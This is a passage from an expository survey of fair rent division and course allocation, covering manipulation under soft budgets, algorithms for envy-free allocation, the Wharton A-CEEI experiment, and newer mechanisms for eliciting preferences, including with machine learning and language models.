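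Suppose the website accepted no rate above 1, and other reports led to the same allocation. Kofi could then claim at most that a dollar off the large room is worth 2 dollars to him. For each dollar off Sami's rent, Kofi's would have to fall by at most 2 dollars, and Ines's would rise by at most 3. Sami can push the rents in this direction until Ines's has risen by 30 dollars, at which point he saves at least 10. If a chain of reported indifferences leads from Ines to him before Ines's rent has risen that much, he can have the small room for less than 330 dollars, which also gains him at least 10 dollars. So whatever Ines and Kofi report, Sami can gain about 10 dollars, and this allocation is not a limit outcome.

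Velez's main theorem generalizes this. If R is bounded, then for every envy-free rule on B(R) and all true preferences in U, the limit Nash equilibrium outcomes are exactly the allocations that are envy-free under the true preferences. *Equitable rent division on a soft budget* (Velez, 2023) states the published result with the existence of a bound as both a necessary and a sufficient condition.

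The proof that people can reach every truly envy-free allocation carries over from quasi-linear reports. It is harder to show that a person who envies someone can still always gain by an amount that does not shrink to zero.

For this, Velez needs a lemma about the lowest rent that a particular room can have in an envy-free allocation. By the lemma, if the total rent falls by Δ, this lowest rent falls by at least θΔ, where θ depends only on the number of roommates n and the highest admissible rate h.

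When a room's rent is as low as it can be, a chain of reported indifferences leads to it from every other room. A dollar off a room is worth at least 1 dollar and at most 1 + h to anybody. So if the room at one end of a link becomes x dollars cheaper, the rent at the other end falls by at most (1 + h)x. Following the chains, and allowing for people who change rooms, Velez finds that no rent falls by more than (1 + h)^(n²) times as much as that of the room in question. All the reductions add up to Δ, so this room's rent falls by at least

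θΔ, with θ = 1 / (n(1 + h)^(n²)).

For quasi-linear reports, h is zero and θ is 1/n, the share from the argument about why somebody who envies can gain. Ines and Kofi exploit the fact that θ goes to zero as h grows without limit.

The lemma leads to what Velez calls the strong manipulation theorem. Let η again be the increase in rent that would make the envied room no better than the envious person's own. As with quasi-linear reports, she can take the envied room if a chain of reported indifferences leads from its occupant to her. If no such chain exists, she shifts rent from her group to the others until one appears. Let Δ be the total amount shifted.

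- If Δ is at most η/2, the envied room has become dearer by at most η/2, and she can have it for little more than that.
- If Δ is larger, her own room has become cheaper by at least θΔ, which is more than θη/2.

She gains in both cases, by an amount that does not depend on what the others report.

The guaranteed gain can be extremely small, however. For three roommates, θ is 1/3 with quasi-linear reports, 1/1,536 if rates may go up to 1, and 1/59,049 if they may go up to 2. With rates up to 1, the proof guarantees a person whose η is 100 dollars a gain of only about 3 cents. The actual gain may be much larger, as Sami's 10 dollars suggest. But if roommates ignore gains of a few cents, the theorem alone does not rule out their settling on an allocation with serious envy.

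### Who bears the cost of the limit

A limit on the rate hurts roommates who answer honestly and whose true rate is higher than the form allows. Strategic roommates are no worse off in equilibrium, because the theorem covers all true preferences in U, including those with a penalty above h.

Suppose Marta's true r is 2, but the form accepts rates only up to 0.5. She enters her true values of $700, $500 and $300, her earmark of $500 and a rate of 0.5. If both roommates report the same values without a budget, the cap does not harm her. They would envy her if she paid less than $700 for the large room, and at $700 any positive rate shows that she prefers the middle room.

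The limit matters if her roommates care less about the size of their rooms. Let both report 600, 500 and 400 dollars. Marta then gets the large room, at a rent between 600 and 625 dollars. At 600 she truly envies the person in the middle room by 100 dollars, and at 625 by 187.50. In general, somebody who enters true values and a true earmark, and pays p, can envy another person by up to

(r − h) × (p − b),

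the missing part of the rate times the amount by which their rent exceeds the earmark. For Marta at 625 dollars, this is 1.5 × 125, or 187.50.

She does better if she follows Velez's questions in order. With an r of 2, the rents that leave her truly indifferent are about 593, 527 and 380 dollars. She enters these first and meets the limit on the rate only afterward. The website then constructs a preference with the right indifference rents but the wrong penalty. With the same roommates, she now gets the middle room for between 500 and 522 dollars and envies nobody.

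She also never pays more for a room than the rent she entered for it, so her utility cannot fall below −80. If she enters her true values with a rate of 0.5, it can fall to about −257. She may still envy somebody whose room turns out cheaper than the rent she entered for it, because her report understates how much she would gain from the lower rent. But a designer who has to limit the rate can reduce the harm by asking for indifference rents instead of values.

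No finite rate is accurate for a person who cannot pay more than a certain amount. A higher limit h lets the form describe the preferences of such a person, and of others with a large r, more closely, but it also lowers the guaranteed gain from manipulation on which the equilibrium theorem rests. The theorem holds for any finite limit, so it doesn't help the designer choose one. If r is an interest rate, a limit of 1 would include everyone who can borrow at 100% or less.

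### Algorithms for room values and limits

A website also needs an algorithm that finds an allocation in reasonable time. Computer scientists usually ask for a polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Quasi-linear reports allow the computer to choose the assignment and the rents separately. In an envy-free allocation, everybody likes their own room at least as much as the room they would get under any other assignment at the same rents. When these inequalities are added up, the rents cancel, so no other assignment has a higher total value. The same argument shows that envy-free rents remain envy-free if people switch to another assignment with the same total value. The computer can therefore solve a standard matching problem to find any assignment with the highest total value. The conditions on the rents are then linear, so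 a linear programme can find the envy-free rents that are best by some further criterion, such as the surplus of the worst-off person.

Minimum and maximum rents for particular rooms add only linear conditions, so the same method works. Gangam and colleagues also give a direct algorithm that shows why a solution may not exist. If the occupant of one room is indifferent between it and a second room, the second room's rent cannot fall unless the first room's rent falls at least as much. So if a chain of these indifferences leads from a room at its minimum rent to a room above its maximum, no envy-free rents satisfy both limits.

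Hard budgets are more difficult because it matters who pays which rent. Suppose two people share a rent of 1,000 dollars and both value the large room at 600 and the small one at 400. The rents must be 600 and 400, and without budgets either person can have either room. If one person cannot pay more than 500, that person must have the small room. In larger problems, many assignments can have the same total value, and trying them all may take too long.

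Procaccia and colleagues solved this problem in polynomial time for the case where each person has one budget. Their algorithm finds the affordable envy-free allocation that is best for the worst-off person, if an affordable one exists. They also show that if several allocations achieve this, each person's utility is the same in all of them.

In 2025, Gangam and colleagues extended the method so that each person can have a different limit for each room, which matters if, for example, one room has higher heating bills. Their algorithm first divides the rooms into groups. Within a group, the differences between rents are the same in every envy-free allocation, so the rents can only rise or fall together.

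1. For each group, the algorithm raises all rents together until somebody reaches their limit.
2. It then looks for a ring of people, including this person, who could each move into the next one's room without losing utility or exceeding a limit.
3. If there is such a ring, they move and the rents continue to rise. If there is none, the group is paying as much as it can.

If an affordable envy-free allocation exists, there is one with the assignment found in this way. The algorithm then only has to choose rents within given limits, so it can also keep them within a landlord's minimum and maximum rents.

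When no affordable envy-free allocation exists, a website that knows only people's budget limits cannot tell who would mind exceeding theirs least. *Fair Rent Division on a Budget Revisited* (Airiau, Gilbert and colleagues) keeps the limits and changes what counts as fair. It calls an allocation "budget-friendly envy-free" if people envy only those whose rent they could not afford. For example, suppose two people share a rent of 1,000 dollars, and both value the large room at 800 dollars and the small one at 400. One can pay at most 600 dollars and the other at most 500. If the richer person takes the large room for 600 dollars, the other pays 400 for the small room and envies them by 200 dollars, but could not have paid 600.

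Airiau and colleagues conjecture that finding such an allocation is NP-hard. For a given assignment, their algorithm finds suitable rents reasonably fast, so in an ordinary flat the computer can try every assignment. They also propose that the two people swap rooms halfway through the lease and each pay 500 dollars throughout. A computer can find such an arrangement in polynomial time whenever one exists.

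### Algorithms for soft budgets

With soft budgets, an envy-free allocation always exists, but an algorithm can no longer start from the assignment with the highest total value. When all rents rise by the same amount, people with different earmarks react differently, so the assignment that avoids envy depends on the rents.

Suppose Alma and Boris each find the large room at 700 dollars as good as the small one at 300. Alma has an earmark of 500 and an r of 0.5, so a dollar off the large room is worth 1.50 dollars to her and a dollar off the small one is worth 1. Boris values a dollar off either room equally. If the total rent falls slightly, Alma must have the large room. If Boris had it, he would need a rebate at least as large as Alma's, and she would need one at least 1.5 times his, and these can't both hold.

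*Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Fair Rent Division* (Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi, 2018) turns this observation into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a total rent so high that everybody's preferences are quasi-linear at the relevant rents, finds an envy-free allocation there, and then lowers the total step by step.

1. At the current rents, each person has one or more favourite rooms. The algorithm assigns everybody a favourite so that the product of what a dollar off their rooms is worth to them is as large as possible. With Alma in the large room the product is 1.5, and with Boris in it the product is 1.
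2. A linear programme lowers the rents as far as it can without creating envy or letting any rent pass an earmark.
3. The algorithm stops if the total has reached the true rent. Otherwise some rent has reached an earmark, or an assignment with a larger product has become possible, and it returns to the first step.

The number of rounds depends on how many different products are possible. If R contains k rates, there are at most (n + 1)^(k−1) products, and rents can pass an earmark at most n² times. The running time therefore grows like n^(k+c) for some constant c, which is polynomial for any fixed list of rates, but each additional rate raises the exponent. A form with the answers low, medium and high, plus zero for people without a budget, needs only four rates. A finite list of rates is also bounded, so it satisfies the condition of the equilibrium theorem.

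This algorithm does not control which envy-free allocation it finds, and some treat one person much worse than other envy-free allocations would. *A polynomial algorithm for maxmin and minmax envy-free rent division* (Velez, 2020) solves this problem for the same kind of list. For each total rent, choosing the envy-free allocation that is best for the worst-off person determines everyone's utility. As the total falls, every rent falls and every utility rises, so these allocations form a path. Velez's algorithm follows this path down from the high total. A step sometimes overshoots when a rent reaches an earmark, and another linear programme then raises the rents until the allocation is back on the path. Velez proves that these corrections never undo so much progress that the algorithm fails to run in polynomial time.

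The method also finds the envy-free allocation with the lowest possible maximum rent, or the one best for a given person. Maximizing the lowest rent shows whether the roommates can avoid envy without paying anyone to take a room. The method cannot maximize the total utility of a group, which Gal and colleagues' method for quasi-linear reports can do.

### Algorithms for general piecewise-linear utilities

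A still wider domain lets each person report, for each room, a line showing how their utility falls as the rent rises. The line can bend any number of times, becoming steeper or flatter at each bend. A tenant could then report two earmarks, with a higher penalty above the second. A very steep fall can also approximate a hard budget.

For this domain, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an approximation scheme. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, and the algorithm rounds the slope of each segment to a power of 1 + ε. This greatly reduces the number of different products, so the procedure for soft budgets runs in time polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the reports. If everyone's final utility is positive, each person's favourite room at the final rents gives them at most 1 + ε times the utility of their own. With an ε of 0.01, somebody with a utility of 200 dollars would gain at most 2 dollars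 by switching rooms.

They did not find a polynomial-time algorithm for exact envy-freeness on this domain or prove that none exists. They showed that the exact problem belongs to two classes of problems that always have a solution, though finding one may take a very long time.

In a typical PPAD problem, the task is to start at the beginning of one path in a huge network of one-way paths and loops and find another endpoint in the network. Another endpoint must exist, but the path may be too long to follow. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in this class. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues translate the rent problem into a game between the tenants and a landlord. The landlord distributes probability over the rooms, and more probability on a room means a lower rent. The landlord loses by putting probability on rooms that many tenants choose, so popular rooms become expensive.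 In equilibrium, the tenants' choices spread evenly over the rooms, and the landlord's probabilities give envy-free rents.

A problem in the class PLS asks for a candidate solution with no higher-scoring neighbour. A quick test either finds a better neighbour or confirms that there is none, but repeatedly moving to a better neighbour may take very many steps before the search ends. The rent algorithm searches in this way, and its score rises whenever a rent passes a bend or the product improves.

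The problem is in both PPAD and PLS, which limits how hard it can be. If it were as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general, every problem in PPAD would also be in PLS, which would be surprising. But if a tenant's choice may depend in any way on the rents of all the rooms, as in Su's model, the problem is among the hardest in PPAD.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also use a 2003 result by Ning Sun and Zaifu Yang. If the rents need not add up to a fixed total, one envy-free rule is strategy-proof even for preferences of this general kind. It charges the lowest nonnegative rents at which nobody envies anybody. Suppose Alma would pay 400 dollars more for the large room than for the small one, and Boris would pay 150 dollars more. Alma gets the large room for 150 dollars, and Boris gets the small one for nothing. She cannot lower her rent by misreporting, because it depends only on Boris's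 report. But roommates who owe their landlord 1,000 dollars cannot use this rule, because its rents need not add up to that amount.

The table compares the domains. The second column shows how many numbers each of four roommates has to report, assuming one bend per room for piecewise-linear utilities.

| Domain | Numbers to report | What a computer can do in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-linear | 3 | find the best envy-free allocation by many criteria, also within limits on rents |
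| Quasi-linear with one hard budget | 4 | find an affordable envy-free allocation or show that there is none |
| Quasi-linear with a hard budget for each room | 7 | the same |
| Soft budget, fixed list of rates | 5 | find an envy-free allocation that is best for the worst-off person |
| Piecewise-linear | 14 | find a nearly envy-free allocation; the exact problem is in PPAD and PLS |
| Any dependence on all the rents | no finite list | no polynomial algorithm known; among the hardest problems in PPAD |

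In a shared flat, computing time should not determine how wide D is. Four people can occupy four rooms in only 24 ways, and for any fixed number of roommates the algorithm for soft budgets is exact and polynomial, even with piecewise-linear utilities. Computing time may matter for a university that places students with private landlords, a use that Gangam and colleagues have in mind. With 100 students and four penalty rates, there are at most about a million possible products of these rates. With ten rates, the bound is about 10 to the power of 18, which is a computational reason to keep the list of rates short even if students could answer a longer one.

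## Whether people can use a richer reporting language

Roommates with soft budgets can describe their preferences in a few numbers. Students choosing university courses have much more to report, because they care about the whole timetable. Two courses may cover the same material, be worth taking only together, or leave a three-hour gap on a Tuesday. A domain that includes such preferences helps students only if they can describe them accurately. In 2011 the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, let two economists test whether its students could do so. *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) describes the experiment.

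### Many bundles, short descriptions

If each student takes exactly five of 25 courses, there are 53,130 possible schedules, ignoring timetable clashes, and a real semester at Wharton offers hundreds of millions. Auctions of many items raise the same difficulty. *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2006 theorem by Nisan and Segal showing that the communication needed to guarantee an efficient result for all valuations grows exponentially with the number of items.

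Designers therefore use compact languages, in which a short report stands for a ranking of all bundles. Additive values need only one number per item. But Walsh (2020) points out in *Fair Division* that they cannot describe somebody who values a second bicycle less than the first, or who wants a cricket bat only if there is a ball. Logical formulas are more flexible. A student could report "statistics and econometrics, or accounting and tax law" to accept every bundle that contains at least one of these pairs and reject all others.

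A short report doesn't make the outcome easy to compute. Suppose two students submit the same formula of this kind, and the computer has to find a division that is efficient and envy-free. If only one of them got an acceptable bundle, the other would be envious. If neither did, the division would be inefficient, because giving all the courses to one student would satisfy that student without making the other worse off. So the computer has to work out whether some split gives both an acceptable bundle. Bouveret and Lang proved in 2008 that this problem is NP-hard. With any number of people and different formulas, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Even checking a proposed division can then take a very long time, because one has to rule out every better division. According to Walsh, finding an exactly envy-free allocation is NP-hard even if people only say yes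 or no to single items.

### Equal budgets of artificial money

In 2011, Eric Budish published a mechanism for such problems called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI. It has four steps:

1. Students report their preferences over schedules.
2. Each student gets the same budget of artificial money, 5,000 points in the Wharton experiment, plus a tiny random amount.
3. The computer looks for course prices at which demand roughly equals the number of seats.
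4. Each student receives the schedule they rank highest among those they can afford.

The random amounts break ties. Suppose two students most want the last seat in a course, and one has 5,000 points and the other 5,001. At a price of 5,001, only the second student can buy it. If their budgets were identical, no price would let just one of them buy it.

Prices can match demand and supply only approximately, because nobody can take half a course. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, state Budish's bound. Let zⱼ be the number of seats by which demand for course j misses its supply, m the number of courses, k the largest number of courses in a schedule, and σ the smaller of 2k and m. Then prices exist for which

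√(Σ zⱼ²) ≤ ½√(σm).

With 25 courses and five per student, the limit is about 7.9, however many students there are. In practice, Wharton's software raises the prices of overfull courses until everyone fits, then lets students buy the remaining seats with slightly larger budgets. Finding the prices is among the hardest problems in PPAD, the class that also contains the rent problem with general utilities, but a heuristic search works. The search used to take about a day on a large computer cluster. Since 2023, a better method has taken less than ten minutes on a laptop.

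The nearly equal budgets limit envy. If Jonas ranks Wanda's schedule above his own, he could not afford it, or the computer would have bought it for him. But Wanda had almost the same budget, so her schedule costs only slightly more than he has, and he could have afforded it with its most expensive course removed. He therefore likes his own schedule at least as much as hers without that course, so the allocation is EF1 with respect to the reported preferences.

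When there are many students, reporting truthfully is nearly the best strategy. One student's report then hardly affects the prices, and at given prices the computer buys the best possible schedule for a student who has reported truthfully. In other auctions, a bidder can lower a price by asking for fewer units, but a student wants only one seat in a course, so asking for less means going without. The mechanism is "strategy-proof in the large", meaning that as the number of participants grows, the gain from lying vanishes for anyone who regards the others' reports as independent random draws. In 2023, Budish and several co-authors found a possible manipulation of the version in use and added a condition to the price search to counter it.

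### Course values and pairwise adjustments

A-CEEI needs each student's ranking of all schedules, and Wharton's reporting language constructs it from a few numbers. Students give each course they want a value from 1 to 100, and all other courses count as 0. They can also enter a positive or negative adjustment for any pair of courses. If vᵢ is the value of course i and aᵢⱼ the adjustment for courses i and j, a schedule S is worth

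u(S) = Σ vᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the courses in S and the second over the pairs in S. A student who values two similar accounting courses at 90 and 80, and wants only one of them, can enter −80 for the pair. With 25 courses, there are 25 values and 300 possible adjustments.

Some preferences are hard to report in this language. A student who wants at most one of ten similar courses has to enter 45 adjustments, one for each pair. Other preferences cannot be reported at all, such as a bonus for three courses that are useful only as a set. Wharton's committee on course allocation expected two features of the timetable to matter most. Some students want a balanced schedule, with at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, and others want a contiguous one, with at most one gap of an hour and a half on any day.

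Suppose every course meets either on Mondays and Wednesdays or on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Priya would give up 30 points to have class on all four days, no matter how her five courses are split between them. She could enter a penalty of 7.5 points for every two courses that meet on the same days. A schedule with all five courses on the same days contains ten such pairs and one with a four-to-one split contains six, so the first is 30 points worse, as it should be. But a three-to-two split contains only four such pairs, so she would be reporting that it is worth 15 points more than a four-to-one split, although she doesn't care which she gets. If 12 of the 25 courses met on Mondays and Wednesdays, she would also have to enter 144 adjustments, one for each pair that meets on the same days.

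With adjustments for sets of any size, the language could express every ranking. The committee decided against them because it thought students would find them too complicated.

### The Wharton experiment

No one can observe a student's true ranking of 50,000 schedules, so Budish and Kessler had students report their real preferences, then showed them pairs of schedules and asked which they preferred. They treated these direct choices as the truth, assuming that two schedules are easy to compare. Economists usually avoid the problem by assigning participants artificial preferences and paying them accordingly, but here that would only have tested whether students could report preferences they had just been given.

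In eight sessions, 132 MBA students used both A-CEEI and the auction that Wharton was running at the time, and half the sessions began with each mechanism. Each session used 25 real course sections from the coming semester, each with three to five seats. In the auction, students bid for courses from a budget of 5,000 points. The k highest bidders for a course with k seats each got one, at a price equal to the next highest bid, and students could trade seats in later rounds. Points had no value after the auction, so a student who narrowly lost a popular course could be left with many points and nothing to spend them on.

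For A-CEEI, students had ten minutes to enter values and adjustments, and they could view the ten schedules that ranked highest under their entries. They were told that honest reports would serve them best, because the experiment was meant to test whether they could report their preferences, not whether they understood the incentives. Each student then compared up to 19 pairs of schedules. The comparison between the schedules the student had received from the two mechanisms appeared at the beginning and again at the end. Other comparisons were between the student's own schedule and other participants' schedules, to detect envy, or schedules the student would have received with a larger or smaller budget.

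Reports agreed with 84.41% of the 1,661 choices, and with 92.11% of those in which the student strongly preferred one schedule. When they disagreed, the median error was 38 points, about a third of the value of a favourite course. Errors of more than 100 points occurred in 2.41% of comparisons. About three quarters of the students made at least one choice that contradicted their report. On average, students gave a value to about half of the 25 courses and made 1.08 adjustments, though the median number of adjustments was 0.

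The table shows how the two mechanisms compare, first by students' direct choices and then by the preferences they had reported.

| Number of students | Direct choices | Reported preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer their A-CEEI schedule | 56 | 79 |
| Prefer their auction schedule | 42 | 35 |
| No clear preference | 17 | 1 |
| Same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Envy fewer people under A-CEEI | 40 | 35 |
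| Envy fewer people under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| Envy nobody under either | 65 | 93 |
| Envy equally many under both | 4 | 0 |

When asked to choose directly, students only modestly favoured the new mechanism, A-CEEI, by 56 to 42. The p-value is 0.094 in a one-sided test, which Budish and Kessler chose because theory had predicted the direction, and would be about 0.19 in a two-sided test. The evidence that A-CEEI reduced envy is stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.022. By session, most students with a clear preference favoured A-CEEI in six of the eight sessions and the other two were ties (p = 0.016), but A-CEEI reduced envy in only five sessions, which is not statistically significant.

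A-CEEI's advantage is much larger when measured by the reported preferences. Budish and Kessler treat this as an upper limit on what A-CEEI could achieve with more accurate reports. The limit is generous because the computer buys schedules based on the reports, and so tends to pick courses that a student has overvalued by mistake.

The students had little at stake, since Wharton would not let the experiment determine anyone's real schedule. Two randomly chosen participants in each session received 250 dollars. Budish and Kessler argue that careless answers add random noise, which blurs any difference between the mechanisms, so the true advantage is probably larger than measured. This argument fails if students deliberately played badly in an auction they disliked. Budish and Kessler can't exclude this, but the participants rated the auction almost exactly as the whole student body did. Wharton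 turned its software into a company in 2017, and Budish holds a stake in it.

### What the language leaves out and what people leave out

A report can be inaccurate because the language cannot express the person's true preferences, or because the person doesn't use what the language offers. The bounds of 2e on envy and regret cover both kinds of error, but adding reports to D can reduce only the first, and a longer form may make the second worse.

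The experiment contains evidence of both. Suppose one schedule has a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses, and another has the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. Without adjustments, the ranking of the courses alone shows that the first schedule is better. If one schedule has the first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth favourites and the other has the third to seventh, the comparison depends on how much more the student values the top courses. Reports contradicted the student's choice 21 percentage points more often in comparisons of this second type. Some of these comparisons were closer calls, but the difference is still 15 points after allowing for that. The students had trouble expressing the strength of their preferences, although the language gave them a scale for it.

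The limits of the language seem to have mattered less. Reports were about 6 percentage points more likely to be wrong when the schedule they undervalued was balanced or contiguous and the other was not, but this estimate is only marginally significant. Such cases account for at most 50 of about 259 contradictions. Budish and Kessler could test only these two features, and students may care about others.

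Soumalias and colleagues separate the two errors in a simulation of 100 students and 25 courses. The simulated students make mistakes at rates calibrated to the Wharton data. Average utility is 100 if the mechanism knows everyone's full preferences.

| Mechanism | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| A-CEEI with full preferences | 100 | 73.1 |
| A-CEEI, Wharton's language, no mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
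| A-CEEI, Wharton's language, realistic mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Students choose in random order, same mistakes | 76.5 | 30.3 |

In this simulation, the language causes a loss of about one point and the mistakes a loss of almost 20. But the comparison favours the language, because the simulated preferences consist of course values and groups of similar or complementary courses, which pairwise adjustments capture well. No simulated student cares about free days. The simulation also treats half of the course values as forgotten, whereas some real students may have left a course at zero because they didn't want it.

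Wharton adopted A-CEEI in 2013 and kept the reporting language. It trained students to think about how strong their preferences were, let them see many more than ten of their top schedules, and showed them the prices, because participants in the experiment had found the mechanism opaque. The share of students who thought the allocation fair rose from 28% in the last year of the auction to 65% in the first year of A-CEEI, and the share satisfied with their schedule rose from 45% to 64%. In the last autumn of the auction, 32% of students got none of the 20 most popular courses, compared with 13% a year later. Wharton didn't survey students' true preferences while the auction was still running, so there is no direct comparison of the two mechanisms outside the laboratory.

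### Better questions instead of longer forms

If students can easily compare two schedules but struggle to assign numbers, the designer can use a few comparisons to correct the numbers. Soumalias and colleagues propose training a separate machine-learning model on each student's form. The model predicts the value of every schedule, and the student then answers questions such as "Do you prefer this schedule or that one?"

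Take a student who can afford any two of the courses A, B, C and D except A and B together.

| | A | B | C | D | Schedule chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | A and C | 135 |
| Values on the form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | B and D | 110 |
| Model after one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | A and D | 125 |
| Model after two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | A and C | 135 |

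In the first question, the student chooses between the two schedules that look best on the form, B and D or A and D. The student prefers A and D, so the model raises its value for A and lowers its value for B. The next question is between A and D and A and C, and the model adjusts its values for C and D based on the answer. The model's values are still wrong, but they now rank all the affordable schedules correctly.

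The computer chooses its questions by keeping a list of the schedules the student has compared, sorted by the student's preference. It takes the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that is not yet on the list and finds its place by binary search, first asking the student to compare it with the schedule in the middle. Placing a tenth schedule this way takes at most four answers, which determine how it compares with all nine others. After 25 answers, the list has at least ten schedules, so the answers give the student's choice in at least 45 pairs.

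In the simulation, ten such questions raise average utility from 79.3 to 87.6, and twenty raise it to 90.2. With twenty questions, the utility of the worst-off student rises from 41.5 to 55.1. Ten random comparisons have almost no effect. The simulated students answer every question correctly, but real students probably would not. In the Wharton experiment, 17 of the 115 students who compared their two schedules twice reversed their choice. If none of them was indifferent, this implies that students answered incorrectly about 8% of the time.

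A language model could answer the questions on the student's behalf. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each student writes one paragraph about what they want, such as a free day or only one of two similar courses. A language model reads the paragraph and answers about 300 comparisons, and a training method that tolerates errors fits a model of the student's preferences to the answers. In a simulation, the resulting schedules are worth 19.3% more to the students than those based on the form alone, compared with a gain of 14.2% when students answer twenty comparisons themselves.

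The language model was right in about 72% of comparisons, but only 60% when it did not reason step by step. If errors are random, the gain shrinks to about 4% at 60% accuracy, and at 55% students end up about 14% worse off than with the form alone. Most tests used a small model from 2024, and a stronger one got more than 80% right in a short trial, so accuracy is unlikely to remain the main obstacle. The larger uncertainty is about the paragraphs. A second language model wrote them from the simulated students' numerical preferences, so they mentioned what mattered. Real students may forget to mention something, as they forget to fill in parts of a form. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so it doesn't show what happens when students compete for them.

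A third approach starts from what the designer already knows about the participants. *Assigning Course Schedules* (Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu, 2018) describes how the Technical University of Munich assigned 1,439 students to tutor groups in one semester and 1,778 in the next. In the second semester, a computer science student could choose from more than 700,000 bundles of groups. Students marked the times when they were available, the shortest breaks they would accept and the weekdays they preferred. A formula then scored every bundle, giving higher scores to bundles with free days, short gaps and a one-hour lunch break. Students saw the 30 best bundles and could reorder them, change their answers or accept the list with one click.

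In the mechanism, called bundled probabilistic serial, all students "eat" probability shares of their highest-ranked bundle at the same speed. When a tutor group runs out, students eating a bundle that contains it move on to their next available one. Each student's shares become their probabilities in a lottery, which may overfill a group by a few seats.

About 90% of students got one of the ten bundles at the top of their list. The allocation had real stakes, but the figure's value depends on how well the lists matched students' preferences and, unlike at Wharton, nobody tested the lists against direct choices. The formula assumes that students mainly want to avoid commuting and waiting, so the domain is quite narrow. It may still suit most students better than a wider domain that leaves out timetables.

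Bichler and colleagues also checked whether Wharton's language could have expressed the generated lists. For a sample of students, they looked for course values and pairwise adjustments that would reproduce the ranking of 4,000 to 12,000 bundles, and found none for any list. This shows that the language can fail to express a plausible concern for free days and short breaks. The simulation that found a loss of one point could not detect this limitation. Because a formula had produced the rankings, the result doesn't prove that the students' own preferences were equally hard to express.

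### When rankings are enough

Because of the trouble with numbers, some universities ask students for rankings instead. At Columbia Business School and the University of Toronto, which use the same mechanism as Wharton, students sort courses into four priority groups, rank the courses within each group, and name pairs they don't want together. The computer converts these answers into numbers. Students cannot report that two courses are worth more together, or that their favourite is far better than their second choice. According to Soumalias and colleagues, there are no data on how many mistakes students make with this language, so it is unclear whether it works better overall than asking for numbers.

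A-CEEI itself uses only the order of the schedules, so the numbers on the form just help construct a ranking. With lotteries, the strength of preferences may also matter. Imamura and Kawase (2026), in *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market*, study when it does. In their example, a school has two seats and three applicants, a, b and c, of whom a and b are of the same type. The school likes a mixed class of two best, then the class of a and b, then any single student. One lottery admits either a and c or b alone, and another admits either a and b or c alone. Each applicant is admitted with probability one half in both lotteries, but the school prefers the first because its class of two is mixed.

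The school's ranking of classes is enough to see this, although a ranking of individual applicants would not be. Imamura and Kawase prove a more general result for markets in which both sides have preferences. If all valuations satisfy a form of the gross substitutes condition, rankings of bundles determine which combinations of admission probabilities are stable and fair, however strong the preferences are. But several lotteries can produce the same probabilities, and choosing one that gives everybody the highest expected utility those probabilities allow may require knowing how strong the preferences are. If valuations are additive and the constraints on bundles have a suitable structure, rankings of single partners are enough for both purposes.

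The theorem does not require people to report numerical values, but their reports are still long because they must rank all bundles. Reports are short only when values are additive, and additive values cannot express substitutes or complements.

### Incentives when people report on bundles

Serial dictatorships are the only strategy-proof and efficient rules for assigning bundles without money in which nobody can change another person's bundle without changing their own. Recent work therefore looks for rules that give people strong incentives to report truthfully in large groups. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, propose a relative of A-CEEI called competitive equilibrium from random incomes, or CERI. Students report only rankings of bundles. Each student's budget is random, and the computer calculates a single set of prices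 at which expected demand equals supply, whereas A-CEEI calculates new prices for every draw of the small random differences in budgets.

The table shows what this changes. "No envy before the draw" means that, for any bundle, a student's own lottery is at least as likely as anyone else's to give them something they like at least as much as that bundle.

| Mechanism | No envy before the draw | EF1 after the draw | When honesty is the best strategy |
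|---|---|---|---|
| Students choose in random order | no | no | always |
| Bundled probabilistic serial | yes | no | approximately, in large groups |
| A-CEEI | no | yes | approximately, in large groups |
| CERI with nearly equal budgets | yes | yes | approximately, in large groups |
| CERI with a random grid | yes | yes | exactly, for everyone, with a probability that approaches one as the group grows |

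The last version gets its stronger guarantee by rounding. The computer replaces the actual distribution of reports with a nearby point on a randomly placed grid and calculates the prices from that point. One student's report rarely changes which point the computer uses. When it doesn't, the student cannot affect the prices, so reporting the truth is exactly the best strategy. A coarser grid makes such a change less likely, but its prices suit the actual students less well. In small groups, this version loses some efficiency. Like the other guarantees in the table, its guarantee covers only students whose ranking of all bundles fits the form.

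Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, instead use the strength of preferences. They start from a problem that arises only with bundles. Two students need rooms for four years, and there are two rooms, A and B. One student is to get A every year or B every year, with equal chances. The other is to alternate between the rooms, with equal chances of starting in A or B. On average, each room has one occupant every year. But no joint draw gives both students their assigned lottery, because whichever room the first student keeps, the second has to take the other one every year.

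Their mechanism therefore draws a complete allocation for everyone, so no room or course is ever overfull. The mechanism is efficient by the reported preferences. As the group grows and its mix of preferences approaches one that the designer specified beforehand, both envy and the possible gain from lying shrink to zero. This holds for every combination of reports that is close enough to the expected mix, whereas the guarantee for A-CEEI holds only on average over the others' random reports. But people can report only types from a finite list, each with fixed utilities for every bundle, and the designer has to know roughly how common each type is before anyone reports.
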